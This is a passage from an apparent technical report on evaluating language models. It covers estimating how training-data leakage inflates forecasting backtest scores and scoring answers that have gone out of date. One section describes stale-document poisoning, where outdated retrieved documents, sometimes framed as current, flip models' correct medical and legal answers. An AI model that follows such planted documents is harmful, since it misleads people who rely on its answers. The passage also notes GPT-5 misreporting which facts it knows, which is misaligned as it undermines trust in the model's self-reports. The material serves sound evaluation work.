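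Zhang and Stadie prove that leakage could have improved a measured Brier score m by anything from 0 to 1 − m, assuming only that leakage stops at the cutoff and never makes the average score worse. A Brier score cannot exceed 1, so the score without leakage, m₀, lies between m and 1. For a measured score of 0.14, the inflation could be anything from 0 to 0.86. Every value in that range is consistent with the same forecasts and outcomes, so adding questions gives a more precise value of m but does not narrow the range.

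The top of the range assumes that, without leakage, the model would be certain and wrong every time, which is implausible. An evaluator could assume instead that it would do no worse than answering 50% to every question. Then m₀ is at most 0.25, and the inflation lies between 0 and 0.11. The upper end is still several times the lead that superforecasters held over the best models earlier in 2026. The assumption may also be wrong, since many of the models in Douven's comparison scored worse than 0.25 on clean questions.

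Similar scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either. A model that scores 0.20 in both periods may be unaffected by leakage, or the earlier questions may have been harder and leakage may have improved its score on them from 0.24 to 0.20.

### How much partial recall is worth

A model may remember only a hint of what happened, such as the general tone of the coverage. Zhang and Stadie describe this with a share w, the part of the distance to the outcome that leaked information moves the forecast. If the honest forecast is p and the outcome is y, the leaked forecast is

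p + w(y − p).

The remaining error is (1 − w)(y − p), so the Brier score falls from (y − p)² to (1 − w)²(y − p)². The improvement is

(y − p)² × (1 − (1 − w)²) = (y − p)² × w(2 − w).

It equals the honest Brier score times w(2 − w). The table shows the effect when the honest forecast is 0.4 and the event happens.

| Share w | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0% |
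| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

Under a squared-error score, moving a forecast halfway to the outcome gives three quarters of the benefit of knowing it, because halving an error cuts its square by three quarters. A model can therefore gain a lot from leakage without appearing certain of any answer.

The formula also implies that leakage improves a score most on surprising outcomes that the training text covered well. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the event happens on every one, with an honest forecast of 0.9 on 90 of them and 0.1 on the other 10. Recalling all 90 expected outcomes perfectly reduces the total squared error by 90 × 0.01 = 0.9. Recalling just two of the surprises well enough to move the forecast halfway to 1 reduces it by 2 × 0.81 × 0.75 ≈ 1.2. The number of answers a model remembers would therefore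 be a poor measure of how much its score improved.

The formula assumes that leaked information always moves the forecast towards the outcome, so it does not cover a model that remembers misleading news, such as polls that turned out to be wrong. It also applies only to squared error. In a coding test scored by the share of problems solved, recalling a solution half the time gives half the full gain.

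### Estimating a jump at the cutoff

Zhang and Stadie have two ways to estimate the inflation, both using information from outside the backtest. One, which economists call a regression discontinuity, looks for a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff date. A model's legitimate knowledge of events should fade gradually as they get further from the cutoff, but its memory of outcomes stops there, so such a drop points to leakage.

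The evaluator first scores each forecast against the crowd's, to adjust for difficulty, and keeps only questions that resolved close to the cutoff, for example within 90 days on either side. The estimate is the average score before the cutoff minus the average after it. A more refined version removes a steady trend by fitting a line to the scores on each side and measuring the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. Using this version in simulations with fading knowledge and no leakage, Zhang and Stadie found an average gap of zero. When leakage moved forecasts 30% of the way to the outcome, the gap was 0.039.

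The main assumption is that nothing else changes abruptly at that date. An evaluator can check this by repeating the calculation at dates that are not any model's cutoff, which should give about zero. The result should also change little when the evaluator widens the window or moves the cutoff by a month. Moving the cutoff is a useful check because developers usually report only the month.

Even a valid jump in score measures leakage only near the cutoff, and probably underestimates it. Articles about events from the last few weeks before the cutoff may not have reached the training data, so the model learns those outcomes less well than older ones. Some questions that resolve just after the cutoff were also almost decided before it, such as a lawsuit after closing arguments. The model legitimately does well on these, which makes the jump smaller.

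To estimate inflation over the whole period before the cutoff, the evaluator would have to extend the post-cutoff trend back in time. Zhang and Stadie tried this on coding problems, and the estimated correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.105 to 0.172, depending on the shape of the curve they fitted and the period they fitted it to.

### Comparing with a clean model

The other estimator, a difference-in-differences design, uses a second model whose training ended before any of the questions resolved. This model cannot remember the outcomes, so any change in its score between the earlier and later questions comes from recency and question difficulty. The evaluator subtracts that change from the change in the audited model's score. The Brier scores in this example are invented.

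| Model | Questions before the audited model's cutoff | Questions after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Clean model | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

The clean model's score worsened by 0.03 without any leakage, so the evaluator attributes only the other 0.03 to leakage. The adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.14 + 0.03 = 0.17.

The clean model can score lower overall, because the calculation uses only the change in each model's score. It assumes that without leakage both scores would have changed by the same amount. The later questions also have to match the earlier ones in difficulty and subject, or the evaluator has to reweight them until they do. A good choice of clean model is usually an earlier release from the same developer, much as Yan and colleagues compared successive DatedGPT models.

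Nobody can test the assumption directly, because we don't know what the audited model would have scored on the earlier questions without leakage, but three indirect checks are possible. On questions that resolved after both models' cutoffs, the two scores should move in parallel. Repeating the estimate with made-up cutoff dates should give a result near zero. Repeating it with a different clean model should give a result similar to the original.

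An old, weak model is a bad comparison because it may know so little about recent years that events from early 2025 and mid-2026 are equally unfamiliar to it. If such a model scored 0.26 in both periods of the example, the evaluator would attribute the full 0.06 to leakage, twice the estimate from the better-matched model.

Zhang and Stadie estimated leakage in the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which scored 0.060 better on questions from before July 2025 than on later ones. The estimate was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the comparison model and 0.055 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training ended in September 2021. Using the older model removed almost none of the recency effect and made the leakage estimate nearly three times as large, though none of the three figures was statistically significant.

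They had chosen GPT-5 before calculating any estimates, because its pattern of scores on the later questions was closest to Qwen's. GPT-5 still failed the check for parallel movement. That mismatch would overstate leakage, so it does not explain why they found no leakage.

The same difficulty affects a check in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026), which compares GPT-4o's currency forecasts with GPT-3.5's over the period after GPT-3.5's training ended. If GPT-4o does better, it may have memorized how currencies moved, but its newer background knowledge could also explain the difference. A second comparison in the study doesn't involve GPT-3.5. It tests whether the forecasts contain anything beyond memory, using a benchmark portfolio built entirely from what GPT-4o recalls of past currency returns.

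A comparison model can also lead the evaluator to underestimate leakage. If its score worsens faster than the audited model's would without leakage, the evaluator subtracts too much.

### Testing the estimators with planted outcomes

To test the estimators, Zhang and Stadie created leakage of a known size. They trained two copies of the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B further on the same 95 million tokens of ordinary text, mixed with news-style documents about 988 ForecastBench questions that had resolved before April 2026, the simulated cutoff. One copy was trained on documents that stated the outcomes, and the other on the same documents with the outcomes removed.

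Each question received 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its documents, assigned at random. With no documents, the informed copy did no better than the uninformed one. Its advantage in Brier score was about 0.01 after one document, about 0.04 after 16 and 0.063 after 64. Even one document can make a measurable difference, though it may have a larger effect in a small amount of extra training than it would among the trillions of tokens in a full training run.

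Results from Hubble, a set of models that other researchers trained from scratch, suggest that this may be so. The researchers inserted benchmark questions and answers into the training text between 0 and 256 times. In Zhang and Stadie's reanalysis, one insertion raised accuracy by about one percentage point, 16 insertions by 21 points and 256 by 40 points. Hubble tested question answering, so its results are not evidence about recency.

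Zhang and Stadie also tested the formula for partial recall. They sorted the questions into five groups by the uninformed copy's error. With sixty-four documents, the gain rose from 0.010 in the easiest group to 0.128 in the hardest. The formula correctly predicted that the gain would rise, but overestimated it in the hardest group because the informed copy used less of what it had read on those questions.

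This way of sorting exaggerates the pattern. The hardest group consists of questions on which the uninformed copy happened to be far off, so almost any other forecast would look better on them. Zhang and Stadie therefore re-sorted the questions by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand. The gains were then 0.068, 0.068 and 0.053 from the least to the most uncertain third, while the formula predicted 0.054, 0.069 and 0.127. The planted outcomes helped most where the model had been badly wrong, but they did not help more on questions that had looked uncertain in advance. For difficult questions, the formula is therefore more reliable as an upper limit on the gain than as an estimate of it.

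An evaluator who didn't know about the planted documents would have looked for a jump at the pretend cutoff. For the informed copy, the jump within 90 days of that date was 0.052, compared with 0.012 for the uninformed copy and −0.014 for the informed copy at a date 120 days earlier. The method detected the leak at the right date, but its estimate was more than twice the true average gain of 0.024 across the 988 questions.

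Much of the difference arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the informed copy learned to answer "no" more often, even on questions it had read nothing about. This barely hurt its score on questions from before the cutoff, about 18% of which resolved "yes". About 36% of the later questions resolved "yes", and its Brier score on them worsened by 0.028. The jump therefore combined better scores before the cutoff with worse ones after it. Zhang and Stadie expect this side effect to be smaller in ordinary training, where outcomes are more varied, but they advise against treating a jump as the amount to subtract from a score.

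### Results on commercial and open models

The clearest sign of leakage in Zhang and Stadie's forecasting tests was in GPT-5.5, whose reported cutoff is December 2025. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1 submitted before the questions resolved, so those forecasts cannot contain leakage. Zhang and Stadie gave GPT-5.5 the same questions afterwards and subtracted the older models' scores from its scores. Its advantage was 0.078 larger in the 90 days before the cutoff than in the 90 days after it (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124).

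The estimate is based on only 60 questions from before the cutoff and 339 from after it. It was 0.087 with a 60-day window and 0.061 with a 120-day one. Moving the assumed cutoff two months earlier should still have given an estimate of about 0.042, but it gave −0.017, with only 18 questions before the earlier cutoff.

The method also produced jumps at dates that are not a cutoff for any of the models, where there should have been none. The jump at 1 April 2026 was 0.030 and statistically significant, and jumps at other such dates reached 0.048 in size. The jump for GPT-5.5 is larger than all of these, so leakage is the most likely explanation. A jump of 0.03 or 0.04 from this method would not be convincing evidence of leakage.

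When Zhang and Stadie instead compared GPT-5.5 with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both have January 2026 cutoffs, the jump was smaller, at 0.034, and not significant. Those two models may remember many of the same outcomes as GPT-5.5, and any benefit they got from that would reduce its apparent lead. The same comparison showed no significant jump for three other models at their own cutoffs. In a separate test, Zhang and Stadie compared five models with GPT-5, using July 2025 as the dividing date.

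The table gives each estimate and the smallest effect that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error.

| Model | Comparison | Estimated leakage | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Jump at own cutoff | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Jump at own cutoff | 0.022 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | Jump at own cutoff | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | Jump at own cutoff | 0.034 | 0.053 |
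| Qwen3.5-35B | Matched with GPT-5 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Matched with GPT-5 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Matched with GPT-5 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | Matched with GPT-5 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | Matched with GPT-5 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

These results do not rule out leakage. The average gain in the planted experiment was 0.024, and none of the nine tests could reliably detect an effect that small. Even the most sensitive test would need nearly four times as many questions. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 were significantly below zero, probably because GPT-5's score changed too much between the periods for a fair comparison.

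The tests against GPT-5 would also miss any leakage that helped Qwen3.5 equally before and after July 2025. Qwen3.5's developer reports only that its training data run into 2026, so the data may include outcomes from both periods.

Zhang and Stadie also ran the jump test on the dated coding problems of LiveCodeBench, where earlier work had documented contamination. Relative to models with much later cutoffs, GPT-4o solved 9 percentage points more of the problems dated just before its October 2023 cutoff than of those dated just after it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the jump was 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model showed a significant jump at the other dates tested. When they compared problems of equal difficulty, GPT-4o's result held, but Claude's jump fell to 7.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

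The method did not clearly detect leakage in four newer models with cutoffs in 2024. GPT-5's estimate was −11.9 points, because the comparison models improved much more than GPT-5 did on problems from after its cutoff. Memory of old solutions cannot explain a negative estimate, so the assumption that GPT-5 and the comparison models shared a trend must have failed. The same mismatch could have reduced the estimate for a model with real leakage to zero.

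### Lookahead propensity in financial forecasts

An evaluator without a suitable comparison model can still test whether a model's forecasts are better where its memory is stronger. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure that memory by giving the model a company's name and a date, with no news, and asking whether the share price went up or down that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". They read the probability it gives to each word and define

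lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down).

A value near 1 means the model gives a direction, and a value near 0 means it answers "unknown". On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose as much as 318% the next day. When asked only about Kodak on 29 July, Llama 3.3 70B gave "up" a probability of 0.9999.

The model's lookahead propensity for share prices averaged about 0.88 in 2020. In 2024, after the model's reported cutoff of December 2023, the propensity was below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries. From 2012 to 2023, the model's answers predicted the direction of returns only where lookahead propensity was above the median.

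Whether this memory affects forecasts is a separate question. Gao and colleagues had the model label 91,357 headlines as good (1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the company's shares, then fitted the regression

next-day return = a × label + b × propensity + c × (label × propensity) + company and date effects.

If the model forecasts from the headline alone, its labels should predict returns equally well whether or not it remembers the day, and c should be zero. The estimates were a = 0.141 and c = 0.162. A label one step better predicted a return 0.14 percentage points higher where the model had no memory of the day, and 0.30 points higher where it was certain. The same pattern appeared when the model used earnings-call transcripts to predict investment spending, but the evidence was weaker.

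Volatile markets could produce this pattern without any leakage. The label has only three values, so "good" covers both slightly good and spectacular news, and the same label goes with larger price moves on volatile days. Newspapers also cover those days most, and the model has memorized them best. Gao and colleagues assume that the unpredictable part of returns has the same variance whatever the lookahead propensity, but the 2020 peak makes this doubtful.

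In a check on 2024 headlines, c was no longer significant. But lookahead propensity was almost exactly zero throughout that year, so the regression had almost no variation from which to estimate c, and a significant result was very unlikely. The labels predicted returns about twice as strongly in 2024 as in the earlier years, so comparing the two periods would have suggested that leakage had not inflated the earlier results.

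The method also depends on the model correctly reporting which facts it knows. Qian and colleagues asked models to choose a value for a dated fact and report whether they knew it or were guessing. GPT-5 reported knowing only 38% of the facts, but it chose the correct value for 61% of the rest, compared with about 27% expected by chance. For example, it reported not knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, then chose the correct value, $55.51. Treating the facts GPT-5 reports not knowing as free of leakage would be a serious error.

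Llama 3.3 70B was more reliable in this respect, since it was right on only 29% of the facts it said it did not know. But it was right on only 58% of the facts it claimed to know, so a high lookahead propensity can reflect confidence without knowledge. Gao and colleagues present their method as a test for leakage, and its result cannot be used to correct a score.

Zhang and Stadie tried another test of this kind that needs only rewordings of the question. If leaked information has moved a forecast part of the way to the outcome, the forecast should still be too low for events that happened and too high for those that didn't. The average forecast across the rewordings would then correlate with its remaining error. This correlation disappears when the model recalls the outcome completely, since no error remains. Overconfidence pushes the correlation in the opposite direction, so the evaluator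 must first correct the model's probabilities. On real forecasts, the test detected leakage with one correction method but not with another, and Zhang and Stadie use it only as supporting evidence.

### Why tests of the training text do not settle the matter

Membership inference tests estimate whether a text was in a model's training data, usually from how well the model predicts its words. In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) applied five such tests to 42,800 financial prompts and seven models of up to 7 billion parameters. For each date, they checked whether the test scores could identify which of the models had been trained on data from that time.

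The tests initially reached an AUC of up to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance, mostly because the scores reflected which model produced them. Some models give higher scores than others on all text, and the models also had different cutoffs. After Roy and colleagues put each model's scores on a common scale, the AUC was between 0.487 and 0.537.

They also combined the tests with a measure of how far each date fell from the model's cutoff. That measure alone reached a perfect AUC of 1, because they used the same cutoff to define which dates counted as being in the training data. The combined score could therefore be high even if the tests detected nothing.

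An earlier version of the study reported that removing suspect forecasts improved a simulated share portfolio by 49%. Roy and colleagues withdrew this claim after finding, among other errors, that they had charged trading costs to the ordinary portfolios but not to their own. In the corrected version, dropping the weakest of the seven models did better than every filter based on the tests.

Better membership tests would not be enough to measure how much leakage raised a score. A model can learn an outcome from any of thousands of articles, so it may have learned it even if a test correctly finds that one of them was not in the training data. If that article was in the training data, the model may still not remember the outcome or use it. Even tests that were right about every text would not give the size of the increase, which also depends on how wrong the model's forecast would have been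 without leakage.

### What a report of a backtest should state

A backtest's results depend on choices that the score doesn't show. A report should therefore give the model version, system prompt, run dates and as-of dates, and explain how the evaluators selected the questions and ran the model. *HindsightBench* (2026), which tests 15 models from seven developers for hindsight, found that its main measure changed with the numerical precision used to run a model. Companies that host the same open model may use different settings.

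The report should name the cutoff date and its source, and show how the result changes if the date is wrong by a month or two. Qian and colleagues recommend publishing the score together with the measured date at which the model's knowledge ends.

A report should give the model's score next to the crowd's score on the same questions, followed by any estimate of leakage. With the invented numbers from the comparison with a clean model, it could read: "The model's Brier score on questions from before its cutoff was 0.14. We estimate that leakage improved it by 0.03 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.05), assuming that its score without leakage would have changed as much as the comparison model's. The adjusted score is 0.17 (0.15 to 0.19)." The interval for the adjusted score covers only the uncertainty about leakage, so the report should also give the uncertainty in the original score.

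An adjusted score makes sense only when the estimate covers the whole period before the cutoff. If evaluators measured only a jump at the cutoff, they should report it separately, because it may be much larger or smaller than the average inflation. They should also report separately the results of lookahead propensity and other tests that detect leakage without measuring it.

Evaluators who find no leakage should state the smallest effect they could have detected, because the finding means little if the test would have missed any effect below 0.10. All evaluators should choose the comparison model before calculating the estimate, explain the choice, and list the other models, dates and windows they tried. With enough combinations, some will show significant leakage and others none, even if the tested model is the same.

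A live evaluation, or a test on questions that resolved after the model's release, needs no estimate of how much leakage raised the score. For older questions, the uncertainty about leakage can be larger than the difference between two models' scores, in which case a report should not rank one model above the other.

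## Scoring answers that are out of date

The answer to a forecasting question stays the same once the event has happened. Many other questions have answers that change, such as who runs a company or how long a shop allows for refunds. To score responses to these questions, an evaluator needs to know when each answer was correct.

### Building the answer key

Each question needs a fixed date, because "How long do customers have to return a purchase?" has no single answer without one. The evaluator then lists every answer that has been correct and the period in which it held. For an imaginary shop, the key might look like this:

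| Answer | Correct from | Correct until |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | January 2022 | February 2024 |
| 30 days | March 2024 | August 2026 |
| 14 days | September 2026 | Still correct |

If the question is dated 5 December 2026, "14 days" is correct, "30 days" is out of date, and "45 days" has never been true. If it is dated 1 June 2026, "30 days" is correct, so the same key also works for a backtest.

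Whoever checks the answers also needs to know the date. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the checking model to judge answers as of a stated year. The model must count relative dates from that year and reject any claim that answers the question only for a later year.

Yadav (2026) notes in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* that databases have long kept a second date, the day someone recorded the fact. An evaluator who learns in December that a rule changed in September can use this date to find the earlier test runs that used the old answer key and need rescoring.

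*ViAdminShift* (2026), a test based on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, records both the old and current answers and includes facts that the reform did not change. Without these facts, a system could score well by treating every fact as changed.

If the test supplies documents, their wording must not reveal which ones are old. Yadav warns against labels such as "legacy" or "deprecated", because a model can read the label instead of working out which version is current. Removing such a label from an earlier test lowered the accuracy of ordinary retrieval systems by up to 14 points.

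### FreshQA

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions in four classes.

| Class | How the answer behaves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | Almost never changes | What breed of dog was Queen Elizabeth II famous for keeping? |
| Slow-changing | Typically changes over several years | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? |
| Fast-changing | Typically changes within a year | What is Brad Pitt's most recent film? |
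| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? (He was not allowed to play.) |

Researchers and freelancers wrote the questions and noted the year each answer last changed. Vu and colleagues added other acceptable forms of the answers and a date for the next review. They left out questions whose answers would probably change more than once a week. A question can move between classes. For example, one asks how long Elon Musk has been married to his current spouse. It had a false premise in 2023 but would become fast-changing if he married again.

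The answer key can also go out of date. When Vu and colleagues wrote, the latest winner of the Spiel des Jahres, a German board game award, was Dorfromantik. If the key kept that answer after the next award, graders using it would reject the correct answer and accept the old one. In October 2024, the project's maintainers promised weekly updates on its page, FreshLLMs. Evaluators should report which version of the key they used, since scores from different versions may not be comparable.

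*How often do Answers Change?* (2026) criticises FreshQA and similar tests for classifying information as current or outdated without modelling how often answers change. FreshQA's classes do give a rough rate of change, but its scoring rules treat slow-changing and fast-changing questions alike.

FreshQA scores every answer under two rules. The relaxed rule requires the main answer to be correct but allows outdated or invented details that don't change it. The strict rule requires everything in the answer to be accurate and up to date. Both require a definite answer, and when a question has a false premise, the model earns credit only if it points out the error.

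For example, a model asked how many member nations the United Nations has might reply that there were 193 as of its cutoff in September 2021. The number was still 193 in 2023, so the answer passes the relaxed rule, but it fails the strict rule because it leaves unclear whether the number still holds. An answer with the same caveat passes both rules if the fact cannot have changed, such as that Ali Daei was the first footballer to score 100 international goals.

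A model that answers only "193" would also pass both rules, even if its knowledge is just as old. The strict rule therefore rewards a model for leaving out its cutoff date, even though that date would help the reader.

Old knowledge can also produce a correct answer by luck. *Succession* had won the latest Emmy for best drama when Vu and colleagues wrote, but it had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could name it without knowing about the later win. Evaluators can avoid this by using only questions whose current answer was never correct before the model's cutoff.

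In April 2023, GPT-4 scored 46.4% under the relaxed rule and 28.6% under the strict one. Adding search results to the prompt raised these scores to 77.8% and 75.6%. Most of the gap between the relaxed and strict scores without search results came from refusals and from answers that opened with a caveat about the cutoff.

### Tests on the latest news

RealTime QA was an early test of up-to-date knowledge. According to Vu and colleagues, it gave models around 30 multiple-choice questions a week about new events from news websites.

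Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test every day for two weeks in February 2026, described in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. They asked six chatbots with web search 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reports in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and GPT-4o mini 69.0%. The best systems in earlier tests of this kind, including RealTime QA, had scored roughly 70–80%.

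The multiple-choice format accounts for part of these scores. Each question had five options, so guessing would get 20% right, but the chatbots got 51–61% right with search turned off. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options on another day, the best systems' accuracy fell by 11–13%. On questions with a subtly false premise, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%.

Many of the questions asked for a detail of a new story, such as where peace talks would take place. These questions often have no earlier correct answer, so a wrong reply does not show that a model relied on old information. The question format may matter even more for facts that have changed. *ViAdminShift* cites earlier work in which models often chose the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one in their own words.

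### Telling an out-of-date answer from an ordinary error

A wrong answer may come from old data or from a mistake in handling good data. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) classifies an answer that is wrong now as a freshness error if it was right when the system fetched its data, and as a reasoning error if it was wrong then too.

If a product cost 10 when the system fetched its price and costs 12 now, an answer of 12 is correct, 10 is a freshness error, and 11 is a reasoning error. Fetching the price more often would fix the freshness error but not the reasoning error.

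To apply the rule, the evaluator has to know what was true at both times. Singh and colleagues simulated a company's software licences, staff, prices and contracts day by day and recorded all 56,370 changes in a ledger. A program uses the ledger to work out the correct answer for any date. The system under test logs when it last refreshed each kind of data, which gives the fetch date.

They asked the system 180 questions, using copies of the data that it had first made 28 days earlier. It made 4 freshness errors when it refreshed the copies on a schedule and 45 when it never refreshed them. With copies only one day old, it made 7 errors either way. The contract terms were 29 days old in both 28-day runs but caused no errors, because contracts rarely changed.

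The rule can miss freshness errors when an answer combines data from different dates, because it uses the oldest fetch date for all the data. Suppose a team had 5 licences at 10 each five days ago, and now has 6 at 12 each. If the system fetched the price five days ago and the number of licences yesterday, when there were already 6, it will calculate a cost of 60. The correct cost is 72 now and was 50 five days ago. The answer matches neither, so the rule classifies it as a reasoning error even though the arithmetic was right.

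Singh and colleagues' results may contain errors of this kind. Their accuracy figures imply that the system made 59 other errors in the 28-day run with refreshing and 69 in the run without it, although the runs differed only in refreshing. The gap could also be ordinary variation between runs.

For a model that answers from memory, the nearest equivalent to the fetch date is its knowledge cutoff. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with a September 2023 cutoff that, after the 2024 Paris Games, names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The paper classifies this as a factual error but not a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. Naming Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, would be a hallucination.

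A model's knowledge can be years older than its cutoff, so the cutoff is only a rough guide to what it knows. An answer key that lists all the earlier answers lets a scorer recognise an out-of-date answer of any age.

### Penalties and refusals

A system can lower its error rate by refusing to answer. Bang and colleagues point out that refusing prevents false statements but adds no knowledge. In Vu and colleagues' 2023 test, GPT-4 declined 60% of the questions whose answers change quickly, while ChatGPT declined 16%.

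Yadav measured how much more often a system gives out-of-date answers when it cannot make such refusals. Yadav gave a retrieval system both the old and new versions of facts such as software settings, then asked for the current value. When the system could decline, it gave the old value on 5–30% of questions, depending on the type of fact. When it had to answer, it did so on 15–40%. For changed software settings, the rate rose from 5% to 35%. Yadav sells a competing product and used a small model with only 20 to 30 cases of each type, so the exact rates may not apply to other systems.

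Suppose two systems are each asked 100 questions. System A answers all of them and gets 70 right, 20 out of date and 10 otherwise wrong. System B refuses 50 and gets 45 right, 4 out of date and 1 otherwise wrong. Across all 100 questions, B's error rate is 5% and A's is 30%, but A gives 25 more correct answers. B's error rate is 10% if only the questions it answered are counted.

An evaluator can combine these results by giving one point for a correct answer, nothing for a refusal, and a penalty of k points for a wrong answer:

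score = correct answers − k × wrong answers.

Both systems score 40 when k is 1. A scores higher with a smaller penalty and B with a larger one. Answering raises a model's score on average only if its chance of being right is above k ÷ (1 + k), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. Evaluators can give out-of-date answers their own penalty, since an old drug recommendation could do more harm than an obviously wrong one. No single value of k suits every use, so evaluators should report the four counts as well as the score.

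A test can also reward a system that always gives an empty answer, such as "zero" or "none". Singh and colleagues replaced question templates whose correct answer was always zero, then checked that a program giving only those answers would score 1.7%.

### When an outdated document overturns a correct answer

Retrieval can also make a model's answers worse. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which had required judges for four decades to defer to federal agencies. Each case has a question, the current and old answers, and a short document supporting each answer.

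They first asked each question without a document and kept only the ones that the model answered correctly. Then they added the outdated document and asked again. The poisoning rate is

answers that became wrong ÷ answers that were correct without the document.

This leaves out questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. It also gives each model its own set of questions, so the rates are not a fair way to rank models.

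On the medical questions, a neutrally worded outdated document flipped 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. For each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

When Ahmed and colleagues gave six models up-to-date medical documents, no correct answer became wrong, and the models corrected 97–100% of their earlier errors. So the outdated content had caused correct answers to become wrong, rather than the presence of a document.

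The table gives the poisoning rates when the prompt described the outdated document as the most current one and told the model to follow it.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.5, which answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without help, still changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers after reading an outdated document.

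These rates partly measure how readily the model follows instructions, because the prompt gave it an instruction and wrongly presented the document as current. The 30% and 37% rates from neutral wording are better evidence of how models treat old documents. But those prompts still gave the model only a one-sentence recommendation and no competing source, whereas an ordinary search often returns several documents.

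### Changing only the date

An outdated document can still give the right answer for a date before the rule changed. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 cases in which official sources state when the old rule ended. They asked each question twice with the same old document, changing only the question's date, which fell before the rule change in one version and after it in the other. The model had to choose between the old and the current answer.

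They measured

gap = share of old answers before the change − share of old answers after it.

A model that always switches at the right time has a gap of 1, and a model that ignores the date has a gap of 0. A repeat of the test also stated when the old rule stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
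| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When given the end date, the large models only had to compare two dates, and they did this almost perfectly. The low scores in the first column may partly reflect missing knowledge. A document from 2015 does not include the date its advice stopped applying, so a model that never learned of the change has no reason to switch.

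A model may recognise that a document is old and still follow it. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones, so the label did not reliably distinguish old documents from current ones. When told to follow the outdated documents, the model gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without them.

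Re-ranking the search results to favour recent documents reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the documents had correct dates, but more than half of the correct answers still became wrong in every test.

### The grader's own cutoff

Evaluators often use a language model to judge whether an answer matches the answer key. The judge also has a knowledge cutoff. If a fact in the key changed after that cutoff, the judge may mark a correct answer wrong because it contradicts the judge's training data.

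Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges in January 2026. They replaced correct reference answers with false ones and wrote a candidate answer to match each. A judge should accept the candidate, since its job is only to compare it with the reference. In a random swap, the false reference was another answer of the same type from the dataset, such as the name of an unrelated person. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer.

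One of their four datasets was the August 2025 version of FreshQA, without the false-premise questions. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted an answer that matched the swapped reference.

| Judge | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.6% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.2% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 50.8% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 100% |

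GPT-4o accepted about 97% of matching answers when the references were the original ones. The results for plausible swaps are a better guide to changing facts, because a company's new chief executive is usually a believable answer. By that measure, GPT-4o would reject about a fifth of correct answers when a fact has changed. It made the opposite mistake less often, accepting the original answer less than 1% of the time when the reference was a plausible swap.

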